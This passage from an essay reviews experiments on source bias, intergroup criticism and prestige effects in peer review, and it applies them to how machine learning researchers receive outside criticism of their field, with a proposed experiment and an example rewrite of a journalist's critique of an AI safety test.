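| The listener is an expert on the point | The gap is smaller | The gap is as large or larger |
| The listener has more to lose if the critic is right | The gap stays the same | The gap grows |

Anger also suggests bias, since doubting someone's knowledge is no reason to insult them or pay to reduce their bonus. The results of the experiments with national groups mostly look like bias by these standards, because neither experience nor good arguments seemed to help outsiders much.

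If journalists gain readers by attacking the field but gain nothing by praising it, a fair listener should discount their criticism more than their praise. A biased listener would do the same, so to tell the two apart, an experiment would need to show whether the listener's view of journalists' motives is accurate. Ratings alone can't show that.

### What happens when economists see a different name

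An experiment on economists comes close to the test needed for machine learning. Javdani and Chang (2019), in *Who Said or What Said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, most of which challenged some part of mainstream economics. The researchers showed everyone the same statements but randomly attributed them to a mainstream source or a less mainstream one, or gave no source. For example, some participants read a passage by Adam Smith attributed to Karl Marx.

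Average agreement was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 with a mainstream source and 0.26 points lower with a less mainstream one. The difference is about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which is in the same range as the effect among national groups. Although 82% of participants said that people should reject an argument only on its substance, their answers depended on the source as much as everyone else's.

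Javdani and Chang then tested whether the economists were fairly discounting less reliable sources. If so, they expected economists to be less confident in their ratings when the source was less reliable, but confidence didn't change. They also expected experts on a topic to rely less on the source, but experts and non-experts reacted alike. The effect also varied with the economists' politics, from 0.05 standard deviations on the far left to 0.36 on the far right. Since most of the less mainstream sources were to the left of the mainstream ones, Javdani and Chang concluded that the economists were ideologically biased.

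The tests are evidence of bias but don't prove it. The "experts" were only 5% of a standard deviation more confident than the others, so the comparison may barely have separated people who knew the topic from people who didn't. A right-wing economist may also believe that Marxists are usually wrong. By Bayes' rule, the economist should then discount a statement more when it is attributed to Marx, and whether this is bias depends on whether the belief is justified. The name can also change how readers interpret a statement, since they may take a vague sentence about workers to imply much more when they think Marx wrote it.

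Economists agreed least with the statements when no source was named. Their agreement was then 0.41 points lower than with a mainstream source, and also lower than with a less mainstream one. Part of the gap between the two kinds of source may therefore be a bonus for famous mainstream economists rather than a penalty for unorthodox ones. But when the study gave no source, it told participants that names were withheld so that they would judge the content, which may have made them more critical.

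The experiment also doesn't quite test responses to outsiders, because many of the less mainstream sources were themselves economists, though from an unpopular school. It had no praise condition, and only around 15% of the people invited took part.

A follow-up study suggests that academic training doesn't remove the bias. Javdani and Chang (2025), in *Manufacturing ‘Economics’ Minds*, ran a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students. The bias against less mainstream sources was more than twice as large among PhD students as among undergraduates and master's students. Training may strengthen the bias, or students who already share mainstream views may be more likely to start a PhD.

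A study of medical researchers was more encouraging. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had faculty members at seven American medical schools score research proposals. They then showed 247 of the reviewers invented scores, supposedly from other reviewers in either their own discipline or another one, and let them revise their own. The reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time, and were not significantly more likely to do so when the invented scores supposedly came from their own discipline.

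This is evidence against a general distrust of outsiders among scientists, but it doesn't rule out a small one. People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another discipline can be more useful than one from a colleague. A reviewer who cared only about accuracy might therefore have given outsiders extra weight. Also, none of the scores were criticisms of anyone's field, and the supposed outsiders were still fellow scientists.

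### Author identity in peer review

Computer scientists have studied how an author's identity affects reviews of ordinary papers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, that gave each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top institutions. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) gives the multipliers as 1.76 for famous authors and 1.67 for top institutions.

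The best recent data on machine learning come from ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers but lets authors post their papers online beforehand. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared papers posted before the 2026 reviews began with papers that became public only after the decisions, or not at all. In both groups, papers from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings, perhaps because they were better. But ratings rose more steeply with prestige among the papers posted early, whose authors reviewers could easily look up.

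The extra rise between the least and most prestigious institutions was small, from 0.06 to 0.19 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on how the team combined the co-authors' institutions. It was statistically significant when the team used the authors' average prestige (p = 0.008), but not when it used only the first author's (p = 0.306). Authors who post early also tend to come from better-ranked institutions, so the groups differ in other ways, and Zhao and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound.

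Reputation mattered most for borderline papers and hardly at all for very good or very bad ones. This is consistent with bias, but also with reviewers reasonably using reputation to settle close calls. Bayes' rule predicts a similar pattern, because evidence of a given strength changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%.

Zhao and colleagues held quality fixed by having five AI models review 600 of the papers with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when its author was described as a famous researcher rather than a little-known one. This shows a bias in the models, which matters because reviewers now often use them, but it is only indirect evidence about bias in people.

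Kanu Okike and colleagues also tested human reviewers. They sent the same mock manuscript to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal and showed the authors' names to only half of them, according to Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*.

These studies show that a researcher's name can influence how other scientists judge the work, but they are about status within a field. A little-known machine learning researcher is still an insider, and most conference papers don't criticise the field. Favouring famous colleagues also doesn't imply hostility towards journalists.

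### The missing experiment

Experimenters could test for bias directly by showing the same short criticism to authors recruited from the main machine learning conferences and randomly telling each one that the critic is a machine learning researcher, an AI ethicist, a rationalist or a journalist. They should describe the ethicist as having no machine learning publications, or participants may disagree about whether the ethicist is an outsider. The criticism should say "the field" throughout, to avoid the switch between "we" and "they" that complicates the experiments with national groups.

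Other participants would read praise from the same four people. Everyone would rate the critic's motives and knowledge and say how much they agree. They could also decide how large a bonus to give the critic, at some cost to themselves.

The experimenters should use several criticisms, because a single one might suit one critic better than the others. One could concern an error that readers can find in a small table of results, another a technical claim that they have to take on trust, and a third a system's effects on its users. If researchers doubted the journalist only on the technical claim, and discounted the journalist's praise just as much, fair discounting would be the better explanation. Bias would be the better explanation if they also rejected the criticism about the error in the table but welcomed the journalist's praise.

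Javdani and Chang used false attributions, but this experiment might not need them. The experimenters could find one real person of each kind willing to sign every text.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each critic needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

participants, where *d* is based on the spread of ratings between people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. At *d* = 0.3, slightly less than the 0.36 in the first Dutch study in *Rules of engagement*, this gives

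*n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 175

or 700 people for the four critics. If *d* is only 0.2, each critic needs 392.

Adding praise conditions doubles the total to 1,400 people. Testing whether the gap is larger for criticism than for praise takes twice as many people per condition, or about 2,800 altogether. At a 15% response rate, the experimenters would have to invite nearly 19,000 researchers. That is possible, since Zhao and colleagues counted 49,246 authors on the ICLR 2026 submissions that received a decision.

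The Gates and Burns survey had about 28 participants. An experiment of that size, with 14 people reading each of two critics, would have only about a 12% chance of detecting a true effect of *d* = 0.3. Even a significant result would be misleading, because the observed difference would have to be at least 0.78, more than two and a half times the true effect. Having everyone rate both critics would help, but the experiment would still need about 90 people to detect an average difference between the two ratings of 0.3 times the standard deviation of those differences.

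## What makes outside criticism easier to accept

Psychologists have tested several ways to make groups more receptive to criticism from outsiders. Most are meant to change a belief listeners hold about the critic, usually that the critic dislikes them or has no right to comment.

A remedy can make listeners think better of the critic, agree more with the criticism, or act on it. Most studies measure opinions of the critic, some measure agreement, and few measure action, although action is usually what the critic wants. A remedy may also help insiders as much as outsiders. The intergroup sensitivity effect then stays the same size, but that needn't matter to an outsider who just wants to be heard.

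### Praise, and admitting one's own group's faults

In *Sugaring the pill* (2008), Hornsey, Robson and colleagues tested three techniques for making criticism of nationalities easier to accept. People were less defensive when critics first praised the group to show that they didn't despise it. But this worked for insiders too, so outsiders still met more defensiveness than insiders did.

Other critics said that their own country had failed to deal with racism too, so that they wouldn't seem to be claiming superiority. This also made listeners less defensive towards outsiders. The third technique, saying that the criticism applied to only part of the group, made no difference.

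In *They Have a Point*, Ireland, Turner and colleagues tested the first two techniques on criticism of racial groups, with 827 American students. Each student read an interview in which a man made three criticisms of the student's own racial group. Some outsiders made three positive comments first, and others then made three criticisms of their own race. The table shows how favourably students rated the comments, on a scale from 1 to 7 that combines ratings such as fairness, constructiveness and agreement.

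| Critic | African American students | European American students | Latino American students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 3.88 | 4.16 | 3.83 |
| Outsider | 2.40 | 3.67 | 2.44 |
| Outsider who also criticised his own race | 2.79 | 3.56 | 2.60 |
| Outsider who began with praise | 3.24 | 4.36 | 3.61 |

Criticising one's own race didn't reliably help in any group. Ireland and colleagues suggest that listeners had already dismissed the critic as prejudiced. The critics also accused the two races of different faults, whereas the 2008 critics admitted that their own group had the same fault, which may be more disarming than admitting to a different one.

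Praise raised the ratings in all three groups. The paper's abstract says praise didn't reduce the effect among African Americans, but the discussion says it did. The averages fit the discussion better, since praise closed a little over half of the gap between outsiders and insiders.

These ratings probably overstate how far praise helped the criticism itself. Students rated the man's comments about race as a whole, and half of the comments from the man who began with praise were compliments. Suppose Latino students still rated his criticisms at 2.44 and simply averaged them with the compliments. The compliments would then need a rating of only

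2 × 3.61 − 2.44 = 4.78

to produce the whole improvement. There was also no insider who began with praise, so the study can't show whether praise helps outsiders more than insiders.

Ireland and colleagues found that students liked the critic more when he began with praise. But neither the critic's race nor the technique made a significant difference to how willing students said they were to act on the criticism, for example by volunteering to help prevent drug abuse.

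### Showing concern for the people criticised

Praise may not address what bothers listeners most, because a critic can like a group and still not care what happens to it. Howe, Shepherd and colleagues (2023), in *Expressing Dual Concern in Criticism for Wrongdoing*, therefore tested criticism that also mentioned harm done to the people criticised.

In their first experiment, 219 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, read a technology professional's complaint that workers rushed through surveys, did bad work and needed tighter regulation. One version added that the professional liked workers. Another added that the people who hired them were often dismissive and set confusing tasks, and that this had to change too.

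On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with the criticism was 3.28 for the plain version, 3.41 with the statement of liking and 3.92 with the statement of concern. Showing concern raised agreement by about half a standard deviation of individual ratings. Unlike in the study of racial groups, participants rated the criticism separately from the added statements, so agreement with those pleasant statements couldn't raise the score.

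Concern may not have made the difference, because workers may accept blame more readily when someone else shares it. But Howe and colleagues report better acceptance in four more experiments. In one of these, the critic mentioned harm to the group from a third party, which avoids blaming the victims.

Critics often care about the group they criticize but don't say so. In a pilot study, 87% of liberals who thought conservatives were hurting America still agreed that conservatives deserve a voice and that people should care for them. Conservatives guessed that only 41% would. Agreeing was easy because the only other option was to say that conservatives don't deserve a voice, but the guess was still far too low.

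Critics can also say they mean well. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* tested this with people who divided an imaginary €20 between themselves and a charity. Those who kept too much received a one-word verdict on their character, such as "uncooperative", supposedly from people whose attitude to sharing money was either similar to theirs or different. Some critics said they wanted to help by reminding participants that they cared about charity, and others boasted of being better people.

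In the first experiment in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, which had 44 participants, people rated outsiders' intentions 0.74 points lower than insiders' on a seven-point scale when critics gave no reason. When critics stated their intentions, the gap fell to 0.13 points, which could be chance. The gap in how fair the verdicts seemed also fell, from 0.16 to 0.03, but the experiment was too small to show that this fall was real.

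A second experiment, with 34 participants, compared offering help with giving no reason. The offer raised perceived fairness by only 0.09 points. In both experiments, verdicts with a stated intention averaged below 2.5 out of 7 for fairness, so a critic can persuade people of good intentions without persuading them that the verdict is fair.

### Criticising competence instead of morality

People can usually admit to a mistake more easily than to being dishonest. In *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021) asked people to recall criticism of their competence or morality at work. The criticism came either from someone in their own group or from an outsider, such as a colleague from another department.

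In the second of two studies, 385 people each recalled one criticism of their morality and one of their competence. They thought worse of the critics who had questioned their morality, and they reported accepting and acting on the criticism of their competence more (an average of 3.42 out of 7, compared with 2.86). In the first study, of 196 people, criticism of competence made people more motivated to improve, but the difference in how far they accepted and acted on it wasn't significant. In both studies, the subject of the criticism mattered about equally whether the critic was an insider or an outsider, so criticizing competence instead of morality doesn't remove the outsider's disadvantage.

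The studies also don't show what happens when a critic describes the same fault in a different way. The competence criticisms people recalled were mostly about poor or slow work, while the moral ones were often about dishonesty or failing to cooperate. People can respond to a complaint about slow work by working faster, but they have nothing to change if they are wrongly accused of lying. All the reported changes in behaviour came from memory, and people may remember their response to criticism more favourably than their colleagues would.

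Rösler and colleagues found that moral criticism caused more guilt and shame, and that people who felt more of these also reported changing more. But moral criticism also lowered people's opinion of the critic and weakened their motivation to improve, and these effects outweighed the advantage.

### Apologies and invitations

If listeners object because outsiders are breaking a rule about who may criticise, the critic could apologise for breaking it. McCrea, Helm and colleagues tested this in *Apologizing for Intergroup Criticism Reduces Rejection of Public Health Officials' Pro-Vaccine Messages* (2024) with Americans who weren't fully vaccinated against COVID-19. Many of them distrusted the federal government, so its health officials were outsiders with a particularly bad reputation.

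Participants read a news article in which someone criticised people like them. The critic was a family doctor, an official from the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or a CDC official who apologised first. The summary in *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, gives an example of this apology: "I realize it's rude of me to criticize others and I'm sincerely sorry."

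Participants thought the apologetic official had better motives than the unapologetic one. The Harvard summary says this led to higher intentions to get vaccinated, but the paper's abstract says only that better perceived motives and less threat were associated with higher intentions. People who already leaned towards vaccination may have judged the official more kindly. The study also didn't test an apologetic family doctor, so it can't show whether apologies help outsiders in particular or whether people just prefer polite critics.

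An invitation may work better than an apology, because an invited critic hasn't broken the rule. In *Respecting Conversational Norms Improves Reception of Expert Messages Among Unvaccinated Individuals* (2023), a doctor from elsewhere promoted vaccination to unvaccinated people. Being an outsider hurt the doctor's message less when political leaders from the audience's own side had invited the doctor to speak. But people may have taken an invitation from leaders they trusted as a sign that the doctor was right.

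### Affirming the group, or waiting

Critics can also try to make listeners feel less need to defend their group. Thürmer and colleagues found that people argue less with an outsider after praising their own group. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022) reports that they also do better on their own task.

This is real behaviour, which makes it better evidence than most ratings, but it isn't the behaviour a critic wants, because someone who stops arguing and goes back to solving anagrams may just be ignoring the criticism. The evidence for self-affirmation, in which people write about a value that matters to them personally, is more direct. According to Cardiff University's *Group membership, moral criticism and self-affirmation*, people who do this become more willing to acknowledge wrongdoing by their group. A workshop organiser might ask participants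 to do this exercise, but it would be impractical for a critic to ask readers to do it first.

Letting time pass doesn't seem to make outside criticism much easier to accept. Psychologists have sometimes found that a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive later, as people forget who it came from. Hiew and Hornsey (2010), *Does time reduce resistance to out‐group critics?*, looked for this effect among university students who had read criticism of their subject area by someone from the same area or another one. Three to four weeks later, the students remembered the criticism rather poorly, but their preference for insiders hadn't significantly decreased. The outsider's criticism also made students more biased against other groups at first, but this effect faded. Waiting may therefore help an outsider who has caused offence to repair relations, but it probably won't lead people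 to accept the argument.

### What critics of machine learning could borrow

None of these studies involved machine learning researchers, so applying them to the field is guesswork. Showing concern for the people criticised is the most promising remedy, because it increased agreement in the studies and leaves the criticism intact. Describing a fault as poor work is also worth trying when that is accurate, especially since researchers seem to prefer technical writing about safety.

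A journalist who complains about hype could admit to the same fault, since newspapers exaggerate too. A rationalist who asks a laboratory for better evidence could admit that rationalists have often argued without much evidence themselves. An ethicist might do best if researchers invite her to speak at one of their conferences, although Gebru's CVPR tutorial didn't prevent her dispute with LeCun.

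Suppose a company announces that its new model is safe because it refused all 200 dangerous requests in a test. A journalist could write:

> This safety test is a fraud. The people who ran it care more about the launch than about who gets hurt, and nobody in machine learning will admit it.

The journalist could instead write:

> You call the model safe because it refused all 200 dangerous requests. The requests were all in English, so you don't know what it will do in Hindi or Arabic. Even in English, a model that gave in to one request in a hundred would pass this test about 13% of the time. People could get hurt, and you shouldn't have called the model safe on this evidence. The company gave you only a week, which was unfair to you as well, and it should give you longer. Newspapers, including mine, also print conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and they shouldn't. Please test the model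 properly or withdraw the claim.

The 13% comes from multiplying 0.99 by itself 200 times, which gives 0.134. Researchers can check that calculation in seconds, unlike anything in the first version, which also gives them a good reason to be angry. A sound argument may still be less persuasive from the journalist than from a colleague, as Esposo and colleagues found, but any reader who isn't defensive can weigh it.

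The second version still says that the researchers were wrong, that people could get hurt and what should happen next. It leaves out general praise, because "I admire your work" would probably improve opinions of the journalist more than opinions of the argument. It also leaves out an apology for criticising, because holding companies to account is a journalist's job and apologising would concede that outsiders shouldn't do it. The remarks about the deadline and the newspaper belong in it only if they are true.

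### What the critic gives up

Critics have good reason to adapt their criticism to its audience. Anderson argues in *Can We Talk?* that when people hear every concern from another group as an attack on their own group's standing, they resist considering the facts to avoid shame and blame. A critic who wants them to consider the facts has to find a way around that resistance.

But sometimes a critic needs to make the moral accusation. Suppose the journalist has an email showing that the researchers did test the model in Hindi, found that it gave dangerous answers and left the result out. Complaining that they had tested too few languages would be misleading, because they hid a danger from the people it threatened. Rösler and colleagues themselves say that not every moral failure can or should be reframed as a lack of competence.

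Howe and colleagues warn that concessions can make the harm seem less serious and antagonise its victims. Their own remedy keeps the full criticism but still requires the critic to discuss the troubles of the people responsible. A woman arrested because of a faulty face recognition system may reasonably feel that the engineers' deadlines are not her problem. She may also want to persuade a court or a legislature, and a complaint written to keep engineers listening could make the danger seem smaller to everyone else.

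Leaving criticism to insiders has a different drawback. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* points out that moral criticism from outsiders is especially useful when members of a group are afraid to speak up. If outsiders need an invitation, the people who invite them can choose critics who won't embarrass them. An insider who passes on somebody else's complaint may also change it. A content moderator might say that labelling violent videos for an AI company gives her nightmares, and a sympathetic researcher might turn this into a paper on how tired workers produce less accurate labels. Colleagues may well accept the paper more readily than her complaint, but a company could respond by hiring fresh workers more often, which would give more people nightmares.
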